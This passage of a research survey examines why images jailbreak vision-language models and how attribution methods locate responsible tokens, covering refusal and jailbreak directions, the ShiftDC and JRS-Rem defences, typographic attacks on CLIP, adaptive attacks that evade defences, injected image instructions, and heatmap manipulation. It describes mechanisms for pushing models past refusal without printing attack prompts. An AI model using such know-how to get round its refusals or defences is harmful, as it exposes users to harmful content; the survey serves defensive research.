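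The plots are only correlational, and the averaging used to make them weakens them further. For inputs with images, Guo and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, including the image tokens. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors and a 12-token instruction, about 98% of the positions in the average belong to the image. Each safe image in their dataset was paired with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. Because the image comes first and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the activations at the image positions are the same for both instructions. The two averages would therefore look alike even if the model represented the instructions very differently.

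Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, avoided this problem by using only the last token's activations. (This is not the Zou who led the work on adversarial suffixes.) They made a text version of each prompt by replacing the image with a caption, then trained linear probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes were about 90% accurate on the text versions but only about 65% on the versions with images. When they applied a probe trained on the text versions to the versions with images, it labelled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

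They also compared the direction in which the image moved the activations with the refusal direction for text requests, reversed to point towards harmless requests. For unsafe prompts that the model answered, the average shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this reversed direction, compared with less than 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images moved the activations towards the harmless side.

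These measurements are correlations, but Zou and colleagues also tested an intervention called ShiftDC, which subtracts the part of the image's shift that lies along the harmless direction. On prompts whose harmful content appeared as words in an image, ShiftDC cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 69.3% to 39.7%. Scores on ordinary questions about images hardly changed.

ShiftDC's success is good evidence that the shift matters, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to detect the harm. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes text models refuse even harmless requests. Moving activations back towards refusal could therefore work just as well on a model that had detected the harm.

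### Or notice it and answer anyway?

Wei and colleagues objected to the prompts behind the first explanation. In many of them, the text refers only to "this activity" and the image supplies the harmful meaning. If the model complies, the cause could be the image or the vaguer wording. Harms such as fraud are also hard to recognise from a picture, so the model may fail to identify the request. In their own main tests, the text stated the harmful request outright.

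Wei and colleagues compared 7,290 of these harmful prompts with 3,000 harmless ones and split the harmful prompts by whether the model refused or complied. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last token's activations varied most along a direction that separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. The direction of next-greatest variation separated refusals from compliance. Linear probes in the middle and later layers sorted prompts into the three groups almost perfectly. Results on two other models were similar. They concluded that the models recognise harm but fail to refuse.

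The separation between harmful and harmless prompts may not show that the model represents harm, because the harmless prompts came from a different dataset, one of everyday questions about images. A probe could have told the two sets apart by subject, style or kind of picture. A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, using the same image.

Wei and colleagues' other evidence is that a substantial share of the harmful replies contained phrases they counted as safety warnings. Some of these phrases, such as "illegal" and "unethical", suggest that the model recognised a problem. But the list also includes "please note that" and "it is essential to", which can introduce any kind of advice. In the full reply printed in the paper, "it is essential to" introduces a step in the harmful instructions, although the reply ends with a real warning. A warning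 at the end could also mean that the model recognised harm in what it had just written, not in the request.

Even so, this second explanation fits the blank-image effect better, because the request is still in plain words and the image contains nothing to misunderstand. It is also consistent with the finding in text models that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. The first explanation may still hold when only the image carries the harmful meaning. The two groups tested different kinds of prompt, so their probe results don't contradict each other.

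### The jailbreak direction

To measure how an image pushes a model from refusal to compliance, Wei and colleagues took the average activations for harmful prompts that the model answered, $\mu_{\text{jail}}$, and for those it refused, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The jailbreak direction at a given layer is the difference between them, scaled to length one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

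For a prompt with image $I$ and text $T$, the image's total effect on the activations $h$, and the part of it that lies along the jailbreak direction, are

$$\Delta h=h(I,T)-h(T)\qquad\qquad s=\Delta h^\top d$$

Suppose the average activation is (10, 0) for answered prompts and (2, 6) for refused ones. The difference is (8, −6), and scaling it to length 1 gives $d$ = (0.8, −0.6). If adding an image moves a prompt's activation from (1, 5) to (6, 5), the total shift is (5, 0) and the jailbreak-related shift, its component along $d$, is 4. Dividing 4 by the total shift's length of 5 gives 0.8, the cosine similarity between the image's effect and the jailbreak direction.

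In the middle and later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this normalised value tended to be above 0.3 for harmful prompts that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. It was also larger for images that showed more of the harmful content or matched the text more closely. Those images also came with more harmful replies, but all of these findings are correlations.

If the normalised value exceeds 0.2, the defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts the jailbreak-related shift just before the reply begins. In the example, it subtracts 4 × (0.8, −0.6), leaving (2.8, 7.4). This point is as far along the jailbreak direction as the text-only activation but keeps the rest of the image's effect.

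Wei and colleagues calculated the direction from 50 answered and 50 refused prompts in Li and colleagues' HADES collection, and left those prompts out of the evaluation. The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for images that combined a generated picture with written keywords. A reply counted as a success if at least two of three automated judges agreed.

| Prompts | No defence | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
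|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, harm stated in the text | 84.9% | 72.9% | 12.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm stated in the text | 81.4% | 45.7% | 11.7% |
| RedTeam2K, harm stated in the text | 49.8% | 42.5% | 21.9% |
| HADES, harm only in the image | 67.0% | 60.4% | 35.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm only in the image | 67.2% | 38.3% | 19.1% |

JRS-Rem left scores on two tests of ordinary ability unchanged and lowered a third from 32.1 to 31.6. Part of its advantage over ShiftDC on HADES may come from the choice of examples, since Wei and colleagues built JRS-Rem's direction from HADES and ShiftDC's from MM-SafetyBench. ShiftDC did much better on MM-SafetyBench than on HADES.

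JRS-Rem did worst on the HADES prompts whose harm appeared only in the image, where a model seems most likely to miss it. But on the same prompts it cut the rate to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V-7B and 3.6% for InternVL-Chat-19B, so the weak result may be specific to LLaVA.

The defence also worked when the attacker knew about it. Wei and colleagues searched for an image patch that would jailbreak LLaVA without triggering the correction, and the best one succeeded on 14 of 100 prompts. A patch made without knowledge of the defence succeeded on 79 prompts when the defence was off and 12 when it was on. They tried only three versions of the informed attack, so a more thorough search might find a more successful patch.

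### Is the direction circular?

The jailbreak direction is defined by which prompts the model answered, so it will partly predict this behavior. With 100 examples and thousands of dimensions, the difference between the average activations for answered and unanswered prompts would separate those examples even if the activations were random. The important test is whether the direction also predicts the model's behavior on prompts that weren't used to define it.

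Wei and colleagues calculated separate directions from HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, with three kinds of image for each. All nine were similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Building the defence from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K instead of HADES changed attack success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions built from one category of harm, such as financial crime, also worked on the other categories. This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to one dataset.

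The tests on other datasets don't fully remove the circularity, because in every dataset the direction comes from the same contrast between answering and refusing, measured just before the reply starts. By then the model may already have computed whether it will answer or refuse, in which case the direction would reflect that result without explaining what led to it.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting half of the jailbreak-related shift reduced the attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and subtracting all of it reduced the rate to 12.4%. Subtracting an equally large shift in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction made the model answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while adding a random direction made it answer at most 1.6%.

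So the direction helps control refusal, and the shift an image produces along it is an important cause of these jailbreaks. Like ShiftDC, though, the interventions don't show whether the model had detected the harm. Comparing the jailbreak direction with the refusal direction from text-only prompts would also be useful. If the two are nearly opposite, the jailbreak direction may not be a new finding.

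### When the picture contains the request

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tried to predict when harmful instructions written in an image will work. They rendered 1,000 prompts as pictures of text in 12 font sizes and tested them on four models. They also put each picture and its original text through an embedding model, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and measured the distance between the two vectors:

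$$\text{distance}=\left\|\frac{e_{\text{image}}}{\|e_{\text{image}}\|}-\frac{e_{\text{text}}}{\|e_{\text{text}}\|}\right\|$$

A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and a distance of 1.41 means they are at right angles. Attacks tended to work more often at font sizes where the picture was closer to its text on average. The correlation between average distance and attack success rate was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target model.

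Each correlation rests on only 12 averages, and legibility could explain most of it. Success rates were lowest at the smallest size, rose quickly as the text became readable, and then levelled off while the distance kept falling. For JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, the published averages for the ten largest sizes give correlations of about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, −0.1 for Mistral-Large-3, 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So among readable pictures, a shorter distance did not reliably go with higher success rates, and for Claude the relationship was reversed.

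Distance was also a poor way to compare different kinds of jailbreak. The kind with the shortest average distance never worked on GPT-4o when shown as a picture, while another with a longer distance worked 38.4% of the time.

In a follow-up study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested the relationship by altering hard-to-read images to shorten the distance. Success rose for GPT-4o and Claude but sometimes fell for Mistral.

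Putting a request in an image doesn't always weaken refusal. When Balakrishnan and colleagues presented prompts as images instead of ordinary text, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 35.6% to at most 7.7%, and Claude's fell from 46.6% to at most 21.6%. Mistral and Qwen3-VL showed smaller differences. In Wang and colleagues' tests of 16 models, instructions written in images succeeded 40.59% of the time, compared with 50.70% for typed ones. Misreading explained little of this gap, because the rates were still 42.34% for images and 50.89% for typed text after they excluded replies that had misunderstood the request.

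### What an official-looking document changes

MMJailBench varies one part of a jailbreak at a time. It combines 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of relevant image, and instructions that are either typed or shown in an image. Changing the wording usually affected the attack success rate far more than changing the image did. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate differed by 79.0 percentage points between the most and least effective wordings, but by only 7.0 points between the most and least effective kinds of image.

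To see how images that suggest authority affect Gemma, Wang and colleagues then compared its activations just before it replied to the same request paired with an authorisation document or with a picture of danger. The activations grew further apart in later layers, most sharply at layer 42. A direction calculated from one set of these pairs also separated new pairs in every category of harm. At layer 42, Gemma paid less attention to both the image and the words describing the harm when the image was a document.

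Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns explain why authority makes the model more likely to comply. The evidence is correlational, because they didn't change the activations or the attention to see whether the replies changed. A document and a dangerous scene are very different pictures, so a model would probably represent them differently even if neither affected refusal. Comparing the document with an equally official one that has no bearing on the request would help isolate authority. Subtracting the direction would then show whether it affects compliance.

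### Features and attention heads

Typographic attacks on CLIP are a simpler case, because the only question is which label the network assigns. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with images that are hard for CLIP, including typographic attacks. The hard images activated more features that were rare and tied to only a few labels. They think such images make the model rely less on the broad features it normally uses.

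That finding is correlational, and the number of classes in each dataset may explain part of it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while the hard sets have 200, 100 and 10. A feature that responds equally to every class will appear tied to fewer labels in a set with fewer classes.

When Jia and colleagues studied CLIP's attention heads on typographic attacks, they found that some heads responded unusually strongly to the written words, and that switching off certain single heads changed the model's accuracy by more than 15%. They found no consistent pattern among the heads for two other kinds of difficult image, unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong and generated pictures of animals in unusual scenes. The effect of misleading words seems to depend on a few identifiable parts of CLIP, while the other failures seem more spread out.

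Other researchers have used this kind of finding to build defences. According to *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a method called Dyslexify makes CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks without further training. It switches off the heads that carry information about written words to the vector summarising the whole image. Suppressing particular sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP also weakens these attacks. Both results come from interventions, so they are better evidence of a cause than unusual activity alone. But chat models such as LLaVA use CLIP's grid of patch vectors, so protecting the summary vector wouldn't necessarily protect them.

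Horiba and colleagues studied adversarial patches in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They switched a patch on and off during a task and found several sparse-autoencoder features whose activations rose and fell with it. To test whether one of these features contributed to the robot's failures, they suppressed it whenever a linear probe detected the patch.

The table shows how often two robot models completed their tasks, with 500 attempts per setting. In the attacks, the patch appeared 3 or 10 times per attempt.

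| Condition | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, feature suppressed on detection | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, feature suppressed on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |

Gains of one to three points could easily be due to chance with this many attempts. Even the largest gain, 6.4 points, reversed less than a quarter of the drop the attack had caused. The feature is therefore a good sign that a patch is present, but it probably plays only a small part in how the patch disrupts the robot. It also seems to have a role in normal behaviour, because when there was no patch, suppressing it all the time cut π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%.

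## Finding the tokens and pixels that matter in a multimodal prompt, 2025 to 2026

Horiba and colleagues knew which part of the robot's view was adversarial, because they had put the patch there. Someone who has only a suspicious picture and a strange answer must work out which parts of the input caused the answer. Attribution scores are meant to identify those parts, but they are harder to compute and check for a vision-language model's prompt than for a short film review.

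Image vectors, usually called image tokens, are hard to test individually because there are so many. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 per picture, and several may carry information about the same object, so blocking them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Leave-one-out has the same weakness with words. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore estimated each token's contribution by systematically removing image tokens, and found that many tokens with high attention weights mattered little. *See What You Are Told* (2025) also found that attention maps can mislead, because some image tokens are "sinks" that draw heavy attention without being relevant. These sinks lie in the background more often than randomly chosen tokens do.

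Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, ranked image and text tokens together by importance and found that existing methods put few image tokens near the top. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two of the methods ranked no image tokens in their top ten. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking.

Long answers add another problem because each word the model writes becomes an input to the words that follow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that earlier words can distort the heatmap for a later one. The picture may also influence the answer mainly through the written reasoning. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which affected the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge".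 Counting only direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranked it second.

Their method, VTRACE, adds up the routes with a matrix $W$, which holds an estimate of how much each token contributes directly to each later one:

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

Each higher power of $W$ covers routes with one more step, and $\gamma$, which the paper sets to 1, controls the weight given to longer routes. If a patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly and 0.5 to the word "badge", which contributes 0.6 to the answer, the patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

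### Deleting and restoring the top-ranked tokens

Researchers test the faithfulness of attribution methods by changing the input, because nobody has a list of the tokens a model relied on. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B answer each question with its reasoning written out, then kept that response fixed. They divided each attribution method's ranked tokens into up to 20 groups. The deletion test removes the groups in order, starting with the highest-ranked. To remove image tokens, they blurred the matching parts of the picture and encoded it again. They replaced question tokens with padding. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the groups in the same order.

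After each step, they measured how likely the model was to produce its original response $y$ of $n$ tokens from the altered input $X$:

$$f(X)=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid X,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

They rescaled this to run from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. With four groups, deleting in the order of a good ranking might lower the value from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.30. With a poor ranking, the value might fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.70.

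The table shows results on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions designed to require the picture.

| Method | What it uses | Image tokens, insertion | Image tokens, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replacing tokens | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| HETA | First and second derivatives | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through attention | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.506 | 0.226 |
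| IFR | Direct contributions, layer by layer | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| Attention rollout | Attention combined across layers | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | Credit passed backwards through layers | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | A limited number of reasoning steps | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | All routes through the reasoning | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

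A random ranking would have about the same area under the curve in the deletion and insertion tests, because restoring a random fifth of the tokens leaves the same kind of input as deleting a random four-fifths. By this standard, ReAGent and HETA ranked the image tokens only slightly better than chance. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Yuan and colleagues never let a deletion curve rise or an insertion curve fall.

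VTRACE did best on all six question sets tested. It also beat the earlier methods when the model's answer was wrong, which matters for studying attacks, although none of these pictures was adversarial.

VTRACE's insertion scores depended much more on the indirect routes through the reasoning than on the step that balances image scores against text scores, though that step resembles the test and might account for part of VTRACE's advantage. The step masks the image, the question and then both, measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit between image and question. If the falls are 2, 3 and 4, the image gets ½(2 + 4 − 3) = 1.5 and the question gets 2.5. Leaving out this step lowered the average insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.602, whereas leaving out the indirect routes lowered it to 0.470.

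The test is also limited because it scores the whole response, including words the model could have predicted without the image. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) found smaller differences between methods for question answering than for captions, and attributed this to the model's reliance on reasoning and language patterns. It also reported results from a version of the test that scored only the words that depended on the image.

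Heavy blurring also produces pictures unlike those in training, the problem Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore focuses on small deletions. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports scores after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On captions, its deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best method's when 5% of the pixels were changed, but only 2.57% lower at 30%, so the measured improvement depends on how much is deleted.

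### Important tokens away from the object

People usually judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the right object. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested whether the tokens that affect a model's output are actually there. They gave CLIP a picture and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and recorded the similarity score $s$. They then added noise to the picture and used activation patching to restore one token's clean activation at one layer. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost similarity that this recovers:

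$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and patching raises it to 0.27, the contribution is 0.7.

Across 100 examples, the correlation between a token's contribution and its overlap with a box around the object was only 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA and Qwen-2.5, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. Some single tokens still had strong effects. When the researchers blurred the images, the most influential token in Qwen-2.5 recovered 80% of the loss on average.

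The overlap measure may exaggerate the mismatch. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In S and colleagues' main example of a mismatch, a token with a contribution of 0.718 has an overlap of 0.049, but it could still lie entirely on the object. Other influential tokens in that example had no overlap, so the measure doesn't explain the whole mismatch.

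A low correlation is also expected if few tokens matter. Suppose 20 of 196 patches lie on the object, and one of those 20 is the only patch that has any effect. That patch is where a person would look, but the correlation is 0.21 because the other 19 patches on the object have no effect. The reported correlations are even lower, but a better measure would be the share of the total causal contribution that comes from patches on the object.

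*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found that most of the important image tokens in LLaVA models lay on the main object. Only a small subset of the object's tokens were important, and some background tokens mattered too. These findings are easier to reconcile if a token can carry information from outside its own patch. Attention inside the encoder moves information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain facts about the whole scene. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sink tokens in image encoders predicted the type of object and the lighting better than other tokens did.

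A heatmap over image tokens therefore shows where the model stored the information it used, which may not be where that information was in the picture. Researchers can't tell whether a map is faithful just by checking whether it highlights the object or the background. To find out which pixels mattered, they have to change the pixels and encode the picture again, as Yuan and colleagues did.

### A heatmap that moves while the label stays

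Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, shifted CLIP's heatmaps without changing the predicted label, much as Ghorbani and colleagues had done with saliency maps. Their heatmap compares each image patch's vector with the vector for a word. Their attack, X-Shift, adjusts the pixels to bring the patches' vectors closer to the vector for a different word, while another term in the loss keeps the original label likely. In one picture, they moved the heatmap away from a bench and towards the background, and CLIP still predicted "bench".

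The attack changed many maps only partly. Across three CLIP models, the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. Overlap here is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either set. An overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the original top patches stayed in the top set, and 0.87 means that 93% did.

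The evidence that predictions stayed the same under X-Shift is also weaker than it looks, because a small change in probability can still flip the label. Babadi and Karimipour report that no label's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but in their comparison with ordinary attacks, the label flipped when the largest change was only 0.0014. They directly report that X-Shift kept the label in two comparison cases.

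CLIP chooses its label from one vector that summarises the whole image, while this heatmap uses the separate patch vectors. An attacker can change the patch vectors and largely preserve the summary vector because the heatmap never measured what the label depended on. The result is good evidence against treating such maps as explanations, but it doesn't show that an attacker could equally fool a method that tracks the prediction. The attack also shifted the maps from other heatmap methods, but Babadi and Karimipour say that these methods tend to give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on clean pictures. Blurring the bench in the attacked picture would help test whether the moved map is a false explanation. If the label disappeared, the bench still mattered and the map was wrong.

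### Finding the tokens behind an injected instruction

A defender can remove the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest in an attacked image and see whether the attack stops. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tried this on pictures altered to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, such as adding an unwanted link to its reply. They first replaced short runs of image tokens with zeros, one run at a time. Replacing most runs made little difference, but replacing certain ones sharply reduced the attack's success.

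A defender could find those tokens without trying every run by taking the gradient of the attacker's target text with respect to each image token. This is slow for a long target, and in practice the defender doesn't know the target. Using the gradient of the first token the model writes takes less compute, but it can fail when the injected reply starts the same way as the normal one, perhaps with "I", because the picture's influence then appears only in later words.

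The mathematics shows why. If the model is choosing between two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, and gives the first a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\log p=(1-p)\,(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2)$$

The factor in front falls from 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so every image token then gets a score close to zero. These small scores mostly reflect why the model would start with "I" anyway.

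Zhang and colleagues used the last-layer vector $h_1$, from which the model predicts that first token. They scored each image token $e_j$ by how strongly it affects the vector's length:

$$s_j=\big\|\nabla_{e_j}\|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

They then replaced the top 5% of image tokens with zeros. They also proved that this ranking approximately matches the one from the full target text, but the proof assumes that the direction in $h_1$ that drives the rest of the injected reply is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself. That assumption is most of what needed proving, so the support for the score comes from the experiments.

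The method worked very well as a defence against attackers who didn't know about it. Across five kinds of injected instruction, the average attack success rate fell from 90.54% to 0% on Qwen2-VL, from 99.09% to 1.64% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.64% to 1.27% on LLaVA-1.5.

This doesn't prove that the method found the responsible tokens, because DiffPure, a defence that cleans the whole picture with an image generator, cut attack success to 0% on all three models without locating anything. A better test of attribution is to compare two scores by using each to remove the same number of tokens. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded on Qwen2-VL after removal. UltraBreak and JPS are jailbreaks that steer the start of the reply, and without a defence they succeeded 71.54% and 97.69% of the time.

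| Attack | Tokens chosen by first-token gradient | Tokens chosen by effect on vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Injected reply starts differently from the normal one | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Injected reply starts with the same token | 30.91% | 24.55% |
| UltraBreak | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The choice of tokens matters, but the new score only partly solves the problem it was meant for. When the two replies started alike, about a quarter of attacks still worked. The percentages in the first two rows fit a test of 110 attempts. If so, the improvement in the second row is seven attempts. The results for the two jailbreaks are stronger evidence, because Zhang and colleagues used all the requests in AdvBench.

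Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded more often. When Zhang and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens at every step of the attacker's search, the final image jailbroke the defended model 19.09% of the time under the tighter of two perturbation limits and 31.82% under the looser one. Attacks can therefore rely on less conspicuous tokens when the top-ranked ones are removed. The defence also removed useful information from ordinary pictures, lowering scores from 62.3 to 56.8 on a general test and from 67.62% to 61.75% on questions about tiny objects.

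### Heatmaps before and after an attack

Many papers on attacks offer a simpler kind of evidence, a heatmap of the clean picture beside one of the attacked picture. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered about 1% of an image's pixels, all on two crossing lines. This cut CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy from 93% to 40.67%. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights regions whose features raise the score of a chosen label. The highlights were concentrated on the main object in the clean pictures, but were more scattered or lay elsewhere in the attacked ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that the attack "disrupts the visual evidence used for recognition".

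The maps show that changing a few pixels affected the features or gradients that Grad-CAM uses, including in parts of the picture that the attack didn't touch, but not that this caused the wrong label. A map can shift a lot while the label stays the same, so a shifted map can't by itself explain an error. Grad-CAM also makes each map for a particular label, so if the second map is for the new, wrong label, one would expect it to differ from the first.

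To make a causal claim, researchers would have to intervene, for example by patching activations in the highlighted region, then in a region of equal size elsewhere, and comparing how often the correct label returns. It would also help to compare the maps with those for equally large changes that don't affect the label.

Numbers taken from heatmaps need the same caution. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL to rate the concreteness of the word "nature" from 1 to 5 alongside an irrelevant image. With a plain white image, the model answered 3, close to the average human rating of 2.92, and integrated gradients assigned 0.2% of the credit to the image. With each of two real photographs, it answered 5, and the image's share was 7.8% for one and 9.9% for the other. They read this as a sign that the model relied more on the image.

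That is plausible, but the example covers one word and the two trends are only correlated. Such a share can also be misleading. Only the picture changed between runs, so it caused the whole change from 3 to 5, yet the text still got at least 90% of the credit. The scores divide up a single output and don't show why it differs from another.

The appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper better tests whether scores identify important pixels. It compares the X with an equal number of pixels chosen by the gradient of the attack's loss on the clean picture. The attack made CLIP give a preset wrong label 94.44% of the time with the chosen pixels and 83.44% of the time with the X. The gradient therefore predicted where changes would be more effective, which a pair of heatmaps can't show. But the X succeeded most of the time even though its position didn't depend on the picture's content, so an attacker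 could use many pixels besides the highest-scoring ones.

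## Why explanation has trailed attack

Nobody can explain an attack before it exists, so some delay is inevitable. The length of the delay depends on what counts as an explanation. In the table, an account counts as an explanation once someone has intervened on the proposed cause and seen the model's behaviour change as predicted.

| Attack | First reported | First account tested by intervention | Gap |
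|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 2013 | 2019: networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images where little except those patterns matched the label. | 6 years |
| Triggers | 2019 | 2019: single words give away the label in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues made working triggers from word counts. | None |
| Adversarial suffixes | 2023 | 2025: suffixes capture the attention of the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked that route and restored it. | About 2 years |
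| Image jailbreaks | 2023 | 2025: images make harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Zou and colleagues subtracted the shift. | About 2 years |

Triggers are the exception because Wallace and colleagues used them for diagnosis from the start and published the attack and its explanation in the same paper. They explained the attack on SNLI much better than the attacks on their other targets.

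Some of these gaps would be shorter under a looser standard for what counts as an explanation. If a successful prediction is enough, the gap for attacks on images falls from six years to one, because the linear account of 2014 correctly predicted that a one-step attack would work. But a one-step attack follows the network's gradient, so it would probably have done some damage whatever the underlying cause. The SNLI word counts came from the data alone, so their success is better evidence for the proposed cause.

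The last row may be too generous. Zou and colleagues tested their account on harmful words shown in images, not on images computed by gradient search like those from 2023. But in 2026 Wei and colleagues tested their correction on a computed patch, and it stopped most of the jailbreaks.

Explanation has sometimes come before attack. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method from their linear account, and the OpenAI team had been studying CLIP's neurons before it put an "iPod" label on an apple. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists several other studies that used interpretability tools to find combinations of features that fool image classifiers.

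The lag is real, but its length is debatable, and it may not be specific to attacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes a general gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. A researcher who can't explain how a model normally refuses a request will struggle to explain how a suffix stops it from refusing. The order of events fits this, since Arditi and colleagues isolated the refusal direction in 2024 and the first thorough study of suffixes followed a year later.

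### Scoring attacks and scoring explanations

An attack on an image classifier is easy to score, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that shared scores of this kind have often driven progress in AI. Explanations are harder to score because they usually have no known right answer to compare with.

Even researchers who agree on a word may be measuring different things. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that look for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a model. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

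$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0 with everything disabled. A circuit that reaches 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9, and one that reaches 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25. If the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, the second circuit is better. If the aim is to reproduce what the model does, the first is better, because 0.9 is closer to 1. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used the same word for both aims, so the benchmark scores them separately, over circuits of many sizes.

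The benchmark's common score was soon useful, showing that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating the concepts tested. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that then used the benchmark to compare new methods. The tasks are arithmetic, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, but none of the tasks involves an attack.

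Casper and colleagues tested explanation methods on flaws they had planted themselves. They trained an image classifier to give preset wrong labels to images containing certain features. A fork in the picture, for example, could cause the label "cicada". Because they knew every planted feature, they could check whether an explanation was right. They showed each method's pictures or captions to 100 people, who had to pick the responsible feature from eight options. With the best earlier method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. One entry in the researchers' competition did better. Two of the five competing teams also identified all four features that the organisers had kept secret. Flaws triggered by an image's overall style, such as a jaguar-like texture, remained hard to find.

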